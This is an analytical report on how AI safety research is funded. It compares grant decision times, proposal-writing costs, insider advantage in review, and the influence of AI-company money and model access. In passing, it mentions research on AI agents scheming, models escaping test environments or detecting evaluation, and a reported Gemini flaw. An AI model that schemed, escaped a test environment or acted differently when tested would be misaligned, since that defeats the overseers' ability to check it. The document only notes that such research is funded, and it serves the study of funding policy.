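Payment terms also differ. AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can easily cover a month's costs, but a three-person nonprofit with an average-sized grant of £450,000 for one year would have to find about £37,500 before the first payment. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* describes an easier arrangement, a lump sum paid once the recipient has submitted a claim and BlueDot has finished its checks.

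### Promised and actual times

The table is current as of 1 November 2026. The times start and end at different points, so the second column matters as much as the last two.

| Programme | What the time covers | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Application to decision | About 5 working days | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Application to decision | No figure | 12 days on average |
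| Manifund regrants | Regrantor's recommendation to payment | Days | Under a week at best |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Application to decision or invitation to a call | 21 days | No figure |
| Transformative AI Fund | Application to response | 6–8 weeks | No figure |
| Coefficient's open programmes | Application to decision | Within 3 months | No figure |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Deadline to recommendations | About 61 days | No results published after 70 days, but one grantee had announced its award |
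| SFF, 2026 main round | Deadline to published results | By the end of September | 161 days |
| Alignment Project | Launch to awards | 98–112 days | 205 days |
| Schmidt Sciences, two calls | Deadline to announced awards | Summer 2026 | None after 159 and 168 days |

Measured from the application deadline, the Alignment Project took 163 days, almost the same as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It looks slower mainly because its time is counted from the launch. But AISI had promised decisions 56 to 70 days after the deadline, whereas the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* told applicants to expect results in September. A researcher who knows the answer will come in September can take a short contract until then, while someone who expects an answer in November might turn down other work and still have no income in February.

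Some of these delays may be shorter than they look. The UK government announced the Alignment Project's awards at the end of an international summit, so applicants may have heard earlier. Schmidt may also have told its winners before announcing them.

The fastest figures also need some caution. Manifund's figure covers payments made quickly "when needed" and excludes the time it takes to find a willing regrantor. BlueDot's average could include some long waits. If nine in ten applicants heard after two days and the tenth waited 32 days, the average would be five days. For someone deciding whether to give notice on a flat, the wait for the slowest tenth of applicants would be more useful.

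### The cost of writing proposals

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) received 3,727 proposals for project grants in March 2012 and funded about one in five. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed the applicants and estimated that each proposal took researchers 34 working days. The total came to 550 working years, worth AU$66 million, or about 14 percent of the grant budget. Proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, but only nine of those pages contained the key scientific information.

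Working longer on a proposal didn't seem to help. Ten more days of the lead researcher's time was associated with a 9 percent lower chance of success, though the 95 percent interval ran from 22 percent lower to 4 percent higher. The extra time may still have helped, because people with weaker ideas or less experience may need longer to write a decent proposal.

Researchers reported all of these times from memory, and Herbert and colleagues had no way to check them. Only 285 researchers gave the proposal numbers needed to match their answers with the funding results. They answered before they knew who had won, so disappointment can't have inflated the figures, but people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to take part.

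The newest estimate is similar. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at four British schemes. An average application cost £24,445 in people's time, or about 3 percent of the amount requested. Since only 23 percent of applications succeeded, the cost as a share of the money awarded was much higher:

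(cost per application ÷ amount requested) ÷ success rate = 0.029 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 13 percent

Applicants bore 89 percent of this cost. The survey also relied on self-reports, and only 11 percent of those invited responded. It found that inexperienced applicants took longer, with a median of 21 days for those who had submitted one to three proposals in three years and 13 days for those who had submitted at least eight. In the United States, *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) reports that colleagues add 55 hours to the lead researcher's 116, and likewise found no link between hours and success.

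Some of this time is useful. In the British survey, applicants spent 14 percent of it designing the research and another 14 percent on reading and preliminary analysis. They would have had to do much of this work anyway if they won. Letters of support took only 4 percent, so abolishing them would save very little time.

Simplifying a form may not save much time either. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports that the total time researchers spent applying went up when NHMRC cut the number of questions on its form. Applicants in a tough competition may spend any time they save polishing the rest of the proposal.

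A strict word limit looks more promising. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a health research scheme in Queensland that limited proposals to 1,200 words and interviewed the best applicants. Applicants reported spending an average of seven days on their proposals, and the scheme announced its decisions within eight weeks of the deadline. Grants were capped at AU$80,000, so some of the time saved probably came from simpler projects.

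The Alignment Project used a similar limit for its first stage. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited applicants to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Only 101 of about 800 applicants then had to write a full proposal. If the first stage took a quarter as long as a full proposal, the two stages together took applicants about 62 percent less time than 800 full proposals would have. Under the same assumption, a first stage that rejected fewer than a quarter of applicants would have increased the total time they spent.

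### Fast Grants

Fast Grants, a programme for research on COVID-19, is the best-known attempt to remove most of these delays. Its founders launched it in April 2020, about ten days after having the idea. According to a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), they wanted an application form that took less than 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours, and payment a few days later. They expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week. In total, they received more than 6,000 and made over 260 grants. The first round met the 48-hour target, and later rounds took up to two weeks. The founders put the usual wait at the US National Institutes of Health at 200 to 600 days.

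Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. Each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application. At least three people read each winning application, but only one or two of them had to be enthusiastic.

The programme was this quick partly because universities had already done much of the checking. Only scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. An AI safety funder could copy this rule and decide just as fast, but the rule would exclude many of the independent researchers who most need a quick answer.

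When the founders surveyed recipients, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. This is weak evidence, because the respondents had all received money from the people asking the question and had to guess what they would have done without it. The founders think most recipients might have found the money eventually, and estimate that the programme brought forward some important work by perhaps six months. A survey of the thousands of rejected applicants would have been more informative, because the 64 percent figure would be hard to believe if many of them had done their work without a grant.

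Research can stall even after it is funded. Fast Grants funded several trials of existing drugs, but very few trials happened, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. Similarly, a grant for misuse research could arrive within a week and then go unused while the researcher waits for a safety review or access to a model.

### What a seven-month delay costs

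How much to pay for speed depends on how quickly research goes out of date. Suppose a finding loses half its value every h months. After a delay of d months, the share of its value that remains is

2^(−d/h)

If a project's value halves every 12 months, a seven-month delay, roughly the Alignment Project's time from launch to awards, loses about a third of that value. A one-week delay loses about 1 percent. To make up for the difference, a funder that takes seven months must choose projects about 1.5 times as valuable as those it would choose in a week.

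| Half-life of the finding | Value lost in seven months | How many times as valuable the slowly chosen projects must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 55% | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 18% | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 8% | 1.1 |

In the earlier example of a call with 800 proposals and 60 grants, using ten reviewers per proposal instead of one raised the winners' advantage over the average applicant from 0.91 to 1.63 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of projects' value is half the average value, the winning projects are worth 1.46 times the average with one reviewer and 1.82 times with ten, so ten reviewers choose projects about 1.25 times as valuable. If ten reviews take seven months and one takes a week, ten reviews yield more value only when the half-life of a project's value is longer than about 21 months. If projects vary twice as much, the break-even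 half-life is about 15 months.

On these assumptions, a funder should decide quickly on a test of whether one version of a model helps people build weapons, even if only one person reviews the application, but can take longer to make a better decision about a long study of how models develop hidden aims. The funder could ask applicants how soon their results would be out of date and sort applications by their answers, though it would have to watch for applicants who exaggerate the urgency.

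The half-life is a guess, and it doesn't suit every project. Apart's tests for the EU's AI Office had to be ready by a fixed date, so a small delay might not have mattered, but a slightly longer one might have made the tests almost useless. The calculation also ignores what researchers do while they wait. A professor can work on something else, but a person without a salary may take another job and never start the project.

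Careful review doesn't have to take seven months. Ten one-hour reviews take ten hours of work, and most of the delay comes from waiting for people to do them. UKRI's distributed peer review produced more reviews per proposal in less than half the usual time. If the value of research halves every 12 months, each month of delay loses about 5.6 percent of it, or £1.5 million on the Alignment Project's £27 million. A funder facing that loss could afford to pay reviewers very well to read proposals within a fortnight.

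Some delays also improve the research. AISI gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop their proposals with an expert. At the same half-life, the delay was worthwhile if it made the projects more than about 5 percent better, which seems quite likely for people new to the field.

### What speed costs

In eight minutes, a reviewer can recognise an interesting idea but does not have time to check the budget, call a former colleague of the applicant and work out whether the results would help an attacker. For a grant of a few hundred dollars for computing time, most of these checks would cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Hazardous projects still need them, even when the grant is small. For larger grants, a funder could pay for the first month immediately and the rest after finishing its checks.

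Money is hard to recover once paid. Manifund reports that SFF withdrew one of its 2026 recommendations three days after publishing the results, because of public statements by the recipient, but had already paid that person a Speculation Grant. The slow, five-month review of the recommendation hadn't prevented the problem either.

Reviewers in a hurry may also rely on names they recognise. A large share of Fast Grants went to people at the top 20 universities, although the founders had not scored applicants on where they worked and had expected to be most useful to people outside those universities.

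Fast programmes are also vulnerable to sudden demand. The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* (2023) describes a programme of €30,000 grants for civil society groups working on AI. The fund planned to take applications continuously, with three cut-off dates, and to decide within a month, but 159 groups applied in less than two months. The fund spent its whole €200,000 on seven grants in the first round, closed the programme, and had no time to give rejected applicants detailed individual feedback. It concluded that rolling deadlines don't work when everyone needs money.

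A rolling deadline can spare applicants a wait, but it can't make up for a shortage of money. Reserving a third of the budget for each cut-off date would have kept the programme open, but it could have funded only two grants each time.

A small increase in applications can make a fast programme slow if it lasts. Suppose a fund's staff can assess 20 applications a week and 25 arrive. After six months, 130 are waiting, and a new applicant waits six and a half weeks before anyone starts reading their application. The fund can hire more readers, reject weak applications sooner or close for a while. Otherwise, it will soon miss its promised decision time. The Transformative AI Fund already warns applicants that its responses are taking longer than usual.

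### BlueDot's small grants

BlueDot is running the largest test of fast, small grants in AI safety. By 1 November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in nine years.

The programme grew out of BlueDot's courses. In 2024, BlueDot reimbursed small project expenses for people taking or teaching a course, and aimed to answer within two working days. BlueDot's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes an early stage of the current programme, when it had made 77 grants averaging about $650. Most paid for computing or model queries, so that people could run tests, train small models or repeat earlier safety research. BlueDot also invited some people to apply. It then raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and later $20,000, and began to cover events, travel and living costs.

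BlueDot's *Grants* gives newer totals, from late November, which include two programmes that the earlier count left out.

| Programme | Grant size | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3m | $3,200 |
| Career Transition | $20,000–$200,000 | 84 | $5.3m | $63,000 |
| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | 19 | $1.5m | $79,000 |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |

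There were 95 Career Transition Grants at the start of the month, so BlueDot may have moved some to other categories. If the counts of Rapid Grants are comparable, BlueDot made nearly 180 of them in about three weeks, or eight a day. Its staff of about 20 also run its courses and have to read the applications they reject.

Applying to BlueDot takes fifteen minutes, worth $20 at the Schmidt rate. Even if BlueDot rejected nine applications out of ten, applicants would together spend $200 worth of time for each $3,200 grant. That is about 6 percent of the grant, less than half the British figure.

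The effect of the grants is much less clear. BlueDot wrote that the early programme "worked" but gave no figures on what the recipients had produced. Its public totals don't show how many people it turned down, how much of the money paid for experiments, or how many recipients would have done the work anyway. A few hundred dollars for model queries might make no difference to someone with a good salary, but a student might be unable to run the experiment without it. Recipients must send a short report within 60 days of finishing, so BlueDot should soon have hundreds, though they will be written by people who may want another grant.

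A lottery like the one suggested for grantmaking.ai would give a better answer, and BlueDot makes enough grants to run one quickly. If BlueDot funded a random half of 200 borderline applications, it could detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share of applicants who finished their projects. At the average size of a Rapid Grant, the 100 grants would cost about $320,000, most of which BlueDot would probably have spent on similar projects anyway.

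## Advantage for insiders

Researchers who know the people handing out money may do better than strangers for four different reasons, which need different remedies:

- Personal ties lead an evaluator to favour a friend, a colleague or a former student.
- A shared school of thought leads an evaluator to favour people who ask similar questions or use similar methods, even if the two have never met.
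- Cumulative advantage makes later awards more likely after an early one, whatever the merit of the work.
- Real knowledge lets an evaluator who has watched someone work judge them better than a proposal would allow.

Of the four reasons to prefer an insider, real knowledge is a good one and the others mostly are not, but they are hard to separate in practice. For example, a regrantor who gives a former student a second grant, for a project in the regrantor's own area, could be acting on all four.

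### Ties to reviewers

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), the best-known study of personal ties, used the Swedish Medical Research Council's review scores for 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. The council refused to release the scores, so Wennerås and Wold obtained them through a court, under a Swedish law that opens government documents to the public. Five reviewers rated each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, on the relevance of the proposal and on its methods. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member, and the council did not let that member score them.

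The other reviewers still gave connected applicants 0.22 points more for competence than unconnected applicants of the same sex with similar publications. That raised the final score by about 9 percent if the other two ratings stayed the same. An unconnected applicant would have needed 67 more "impact points" (95 percent interval 29 to 105) to make up the difference. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 3 is worth three points, and the average applicant had 40. Women faced a penalty of almost the same size.

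Only about 14 of the applicants had ties to a reviewer, and journal prestige is a crude measure of ability. The reviewers might also have had accurate information about their colleagues' protégés, and Wennerås and Wold did not follow the applicants to check. But the effect of ties also appeared in a later set of applications to the council, in which people with ties to a reviewer scored about 15 percent higher, although women by then scored higher than comparable men.

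### Experts judging their own field

Reviewers who work on the same topic as an applicant may be better informed but less impartial. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found both effects at the NIH and concluded that the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. According to an earlier draft (Li, 2013), the study used almost 100,000 applications.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom equally many reviewers had cited, and checked whether an applicant did better when more of those reviewers were permanent members of the committee. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary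 ones. To judge the quality of rejected proposals, Li looked for papers the applicants published on the same topic too soon for a grant to have affected them. This was possible because NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished.

Each additional permanent member of an NIH committee who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in the application's quality. Having such a member also made the committee over 50 percent more sensitive to quality, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). If the NIH had treated applicants cited by permanent members like everyone else, the quality of the research it funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent, measured by later publications and citations.

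That is a small gain, and it doesn't account for how bias affects people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li suggested that a student from a minority or a rural institution might not enter a field that looked "very clubby". The gain may also be smaller in AI safety, where proposals are less likely to describe nearly finished work that an expert can assess.

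An experiment at an American medical school found that experts can be harder on their own field (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*). Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on endocrine-related disease. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's identities. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. If only the closest experts had judged each proposal, its place in the ranking would have changed by more than 30 on average.

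Evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals, though a little novelty helped. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse on average.

The two studies may be compatible. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, whereas the medical school's evaluators saw only an idea. Experts may notice more faults in a proposal from their own area but still support people from that area when they know who they are. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, an AI safety funder should worry less about specialists overrating familiar experiments in anonymous proposals, and more about them favoring applicants from their own area whose identities they know.

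### Early awards and later money

Cumulative advantage is easiest to measure near a funding cut-off, where winners and losers are almost alike. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. Over the next eight years, not counting that grant, the narrow winners raised more than twice as much as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The grant had no detectable effect on publications or citations, but 28 percent of the narrow winners became full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

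Some of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Among narrow winners, 59 percent applied for a mid-career grant and 26 percent won one. Among narrow losers, 40 percent applied and 10 percent won. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate as before, about 15 percent would have won. On that basis, different application rates explain about 30 percent of the gap. Using the winners' success rate instead gives about 50 percent. Both figures are rough, because the losers who gave up may have been weaker than those who tried again.

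The remaining gap could come from reviewers being impressed by the first award, or from winners having more time and money to write the next proposal. Gigerenzer and colleagues add that some concentration of funding is reasonable, since researchers differ in quality. The Dutch effect looks unusually large. Across 14 programmes in Europe and North America, 20 percent of applicants who narrowly won a grant received a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18 percent of those who narrowly missed out.

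*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) found a similar pattern among 814 people who reached the last stage of the early-career schemes at Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. The 408 winners had much higher research income in later years than the losers, after the two groups were weighted to match in age, publications, earlier funding and other characteristics. Winning had no measurable effect on how much they published, and the study's interval allows only a small one. Winners received more citations than losers among women but not among men.

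Weighting cannot correct for qualities that the council's board saw but the data do not record. Stavropoulou and Viney also excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere. These were probably among the strongest unsuccessful applicants, so excluding them would tend to exaggerate the benefit of winning. This makes the lack of an effect on publications more convincing.

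These results are a reason not to treat an AI safety researcher's later grants as proof that the first one was a good choice. They do not show that first grants achieve nothing in AI safety. Many rejected applicants in the Dutch and British schemes stayed in paid academic jobs and kept publishing, while an independent researcher who is turned down may have to stop doing research.

### Closed entry in AI safety

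Much of the money in AI safety is closed to outside applicants. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, although people can email it about ideas. Manifund reports that Macroscopic finds most of its grants itself and does not respond to most proposals. The OpenAI Foundation and AISTOF are also closed to applications. Together, these four account for about a quarter of what Manifund expects the main funders to give in 2026. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is smaller, supports only projects it finds itself.

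FAR.AI has used nominations to award grants to other researchers, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more, but it also promised open calls. The programme is meant for academics and independent researchers, but all four grantees it lists work at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich). Four grants are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how nominations can miss independent researchers.

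People who live far from the field's main hubs are less likely to meet someone who could nominate them. The Foresight Institute strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its centres in San Francisco or Berlin. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. It also holds its incubator week in the city, though it pays participants' expenses. Mercor funds only applicants in the United States or Britain. By contrast, Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin accepts proposals of one to three pages from anywhere.

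### The same people in several roles

Many of the people who choose AI safety grants also receive them or advise other funders. Blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme covers many causes besides AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) discloses that two of the programme's 42 grantees that year were also evaluators for it. Each got $50,000, and an outside funder shared the cost because of the conflict of interest. The table lists one of these cases along with others from AI safety.

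| Person or organisation | Money received | Role in other people's grants |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Grants from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF | Makes its own grants; advises on disputed SFF grants; its chief executive, Adam Gleave, has been a Manifund regrantor |
| Oliver Habryka | $135,000 from Manifund regrantors for Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates projects for it; evaluated AI projects for ACX Grants |
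| Ethan Perez | A grant through Manifund | Manifund regrantor |
| Lowe Lundin | About $0.9 million from the Long-Term Future Fund for the Transformative AI Fund | Heads the Transformative AI Fund; evaluates for Lightcone Commons |
| JueYan Zhang | – | Runs AISTOF; sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme |
| Nuño Sempere | $50,000 from ACX Grants | ACX Grants evaluator |

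None of this shows that anyone got an undeserved grant. People who are good at research are often asked to judge it, and the field is small. But someone who may need a colleague's support next year has a reason to be kind to that colleague now. The overlap also means several funders can reject an applicant because of one person's opinion. ACX Grants and Lightcone Commons, for instance, have both used Habryka and Stuart Buck as evaluators.

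Manifund is aware of the problem and says it wants more regrantors from different fields, countries and age groups. It has published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom have agreed. Only one appears under the heading for people with interesting networks, and that person is on leave from college to work at Constellation, where another person on the list also works.

### Who applies and who wins

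No AI safety funder appears to publish separate success rates for applicants its evaluators know and applicants they do not. Most public figures are totals. For example, grantmaking.ai and the Corrigibility Research Fund give the numbers of applications and awards but do not break them down by country, career stage or earlier funding. Closed funders have no applicants to count, so even a complete list of their grants would not show which researchers they missed.

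The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries and funded projects in eight. Without the number of applications from each country, these figures are not evidence of bias either way. AISI funded only about 7.5 percent of applicants, so a country with five applications of average quality would have had a 68 percent chance of getting nothing.

Even a large gap between insiders and strangers would not prove favouritism, because better information alone can produce one. Take two groups of applicants who are equally good on average, one known to the evaluator and the other not. The evaluator's opinion of a stranger's proposal has a reliability of 0.23, like a single review at the Research Council of Norway. For someone the evaluator has worked with, assume 0.5. A sensible evaluator discounts unreliable impressions, so the estimates for strangers stay closer to the average. The standard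 deviation of the estimates is the square root of the reliability, in units of the standard deviation of true quality:

strangers: √0.23 ≈ 0.48; known applicants: √0.5 ≈ 0.71

If the evaluator funds everyone with an estimate at least one standard deviation above average, about 1.9 percent of strangers and 7.9 percent of known applicants get money. Known applicants are therefore about four times as likely to be funded, even without any favouritism.

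Funders could check for favouritism by comparing the projects they only just decided to fund. If the projects by people the evaluators knew usually turn out worse than those by strangers, the evaluators have been too generous to people they knew. Evaluators would need to record their connection to each applicant when they make the decision, which takes a few seconds.

### What personal knowledge adds

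A proposal shows how well someone writes about research, unless a chatbot wrote it. A supervisor or colleague may know whether the applicant notices their own mistakes, finishes what they start and drops ideas that aren't working. This knowledge matters most when the applicant has no credentials, since a panel has little else to go on. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, meets early-career researchers through mentoring and has used those contacts to find people to fund, according to Manifund. Joseph Bloom had a short record when regrantors backed him, and it would have impressed few conventional panels.

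This is a good argument for letting insiders choose some grants. But the little-known people they find are usually people they already know. A researcher in Nairobi who is as talented as Bloom doesn't benefit from a regrantor's judgment if the two never meet. In the example above, the fairest way to close the gap is to learn more about strangers through an interview or a short paid trial. If that raised the reliability of opinions about them to 0.5, they would have the same 7.9 percent chance as people the evaluator already knew.

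### Remedies and their evidence

Open applications let people the funder doesn't know apply. The British Academy's applicants became more diverse after a well-publicised change, which suggests that such a change can bring in new people. Openness does not guarantee equal treatment afterwards, as the large share of Fast Grants that went to top universities shows. FAR.AI uses nominations because it lacks the time to evaluate applications, which is a serious reason for a small team but a much weaker one for a funder giving away $100 million. Reading 1,000 notes of 500 words, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours and cost less than $7,000 at the Schmidt rate. The funder could still make most of its grants through its own searches. GTR already accepts both applications and nominations.

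Recusal, in which evaluators with a conflict stand aside, is necessary but weak. The Swedish council's rule did not remove the advantage of applicants with ties to an evaluator, perhaps because the remaining reviewers knew whose protégé they were judging. Sending these applicants' proposals to a different panel would be better. However, Li's results suggest that excluding everyone who works on the same topic as the applicant would make decisions slightly worse. A reasonable rule would exclude friends, close colleagues, recent supervisors and anyone with money at stake, but not people who merely cite the applicant.

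Even in a small field, a group can usually excuse evaluators who have close ties to an applicant. If each of 12 evaluators had a 30 percent chance of such a tie, about eight would still be free to judge. A single regrantor has nobody to hand the decision to. Very broad conflict-of-interest rules can also hurt the applicants funders know best. Astral Codex Ten said that complicated conflicts of interest were one reason it could not fund some great ideas.

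Blinding, which hides applicants' names, should reduce the influence of personal ties and earlier awards, but the evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, researchers put fake names on 48 NIH proposals to suggest white or Black men and women, then sent them to several hundred scientists. The Scientist's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* reports that the names' implied race and gender made no difference. But the reviewers did not know anyone behind the fake names, so the experiment could not test whether reviewers favour their friends. Blinding also would not help novel ideas, since Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators marked those down without knowing who had written them.

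Blinding also hides useful insider knowledge, so it works best as a first stage. Evaluators could score an anonymous 500-word description of the experiment, then see the applicant's record and speak to people who know their work. Some evaluators would still guess who the applicant is, because researchers in this field discuss their plans online. A blinded stage therefore probably protects unknown applicants mainly by hiding that they are unknown.

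Evaluators from other fields are less likely to have friends among the applicants or to belong to one side of a dispute within AI safety, but they also know less about the field. In the medical school experiment, experts' rankings seemed more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups, especially for the best proposals. A funder could use outsiders to decide whether an unusual project deserves a closer look and specialists to check whether the experiment would work. Outsiders may be easier to find than funders assume. ACX Grants never called on about 100 people who had offered to evaluate or advise, though many of them worked in areas where it had no suitable applications.

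Reserving a budget for first-time applicants directly addresses cumulative advantage, but none of these studies tested it. The Dutch results suggest that the funder would lose little by doing so, because applicants who narrowly won funding produced no more than those who narrowly missed it. In the earlier lottery example, drawing half of the 60 winners from proposals near the funding line gave up only about 4 percent of the advantage of ranking. Reserving ten places should give up less than that if the best first-time applicants also score near the line. If they score far below it, the funder should leave some of the places empty.

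First-time applicants can still be insiders. Timaeus would have qualified as one in 2023, even though its main backer was its founder's former mentor. A funder that wants to reach strangers should therefore reserve some money for people none of its evaluators know.

The cheapest measure would be to tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest, so that those who narrowly missed don't conclude that another attempt is hopeless. If AISI had told the best 100 applicants who missed the Alignment Project's shortlist that they had nearly made it, even in a single sentence, some of them might have stayed in the field.

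## Money, computing power and model access from AI companies

AI companies support some of the research that tests their own products by giving outside researchers money, computing credits and access to their models. Researchers can come to depend on all three, but some are much harder to replace than others. Money is the easiest to replace, because a foundation grant can buy the same things. Computing credits are harder, because a team may have to rebuild its software to use another company's machines. Access to a closed model such as Gemini can't be replaced, because only Google can grant it.

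A company can influence research without having a veto. Suppose a team with a budget of $500,000 a year thinks an embarrassing paper would carry a 20 percent chance of losing a company's support. The expected loss is $10,000 if the company provides a tenth of the budget in cash, and $80,000 if it provides 80 percent. But if the company provides only $25,000 worth of free queries, and all of the team's work is on that company's model, the expected loss is $100,000, because losing access would stop the whole year's work. The team may choose a safer question without anyone at the company knowing.

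In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined how independent twelve African AI evaluation projects were. They count evaluators as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgment, publish freely, repeat their tests and keep going over time. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's computing or models were rated "partial" at best. The only two teams rated highly were one with grant-funded computing and one that used university computers and paid for some cloud services.

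Adan and colleagues concede that their definitions partly guarantee this result, but one of their cases shows how a project can depend on a company in several ways at once. The team behind Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several team members worked there. The team published independently, but OpenAI could have ended their access at any time.

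### Cash from companies

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project in February 2026. This is about a fifth of the project's funding pool and enough for about 12 average grants. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how AISI chooses projects, and only lets AISI fund more of the projects it has already vetted.

This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI announced its gift just as AISI was announcing the winners. It would be harder to believe for a later round, since AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. According to UK AISI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had backed the project since its launch. AISI also tests companies' models itself and needs their cooperation to do it well, so it faces some of the same pressure as its grantees.

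The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's page on the fund lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers, along with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. An earlier version of the page described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian, an outside organisation. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, has run the fund directly since then.

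In December 2025, the AI Safety Fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One went to Apollo Research for software that watches AI agents for signs of scheming. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

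Pooled company funding does not always stop grantees from reporting problems with a company's products. FAR.AI names this fund, which Google helps finance, among its main supporters, yet it still reported the flaw it found in Gemini. FAR.AI could risk annoying Google because most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving. It says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that having several funders helps it stay independent. A three-person group with one company-backed grant would be taking a bigger risk by reporting such a flaw.

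The OpenAI Foundation could soon be a much larger source of money. By late September it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund quotes. Safety of AI models is one of four areas within one of its three main programmes, and the foundation is hiring a programme officer for it. The foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so it would lose money if research drove away OpenAI's customers. It might lose far more from an accident that better research could have prevented, which gives it a reason to want flaws fixed but not necessarily published.

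Mercor's $5 million fund has a milder conflict of interest. It covers many of the topics independent researchers care about, including whether models can escape from test environments or detect that they are being tested. It accepts small startups only if they do not sell AI training data, a rule that seems meant to exclude Mercor's competitors. Some of the money may also return to Mercor when grantees hire experts from its platform.

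### Donations from employees

Employees of AI companies can give their own money, and some have a lot to give after Anthropic's share sale. They can donate to a fund or pick projects themselves. Manifund, for example, lets people with at least $50,000 a year to give act as self-funded regrantors. The regrantors choose the grants, and Manifund signs the agreements, makes the payments and publishes the details. Manifund can also pay individuals and for-profit companies, which many charitable accounts cannot do directly. If 100 employees each gave the minimum, they would give $5 million a year, compared with the $8 million that Manifund expects to give in 2026.

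Employees of AI companies can use their own money to fund the company's critics without their employer's approval, and they may know better than anyone which outside experiments are worth doing. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus, works at Anthropic, though the money Hubinger regranted came from other people. Employees who donate their own money have usually earned some of it in company shares, and they may not want to pay for a study that makes colleagues look careless.

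A grantee with many donors is less protected than it seems if those donors all work for the same company, because their wealth depends on the same shares. The donors may also agree about which research is useful, because they work on the same models and read the same internal documents.

A sensible rule would let AI company employees fund most research freely, with their employer's name on the public grant page. For projects meant mainly to test their own employer's models, they would instead give to a pooled fund and let someone else choose the grants. Outside research would still benefit from their money, but it would lose some of their knowledge.

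### Evidence from drug trials

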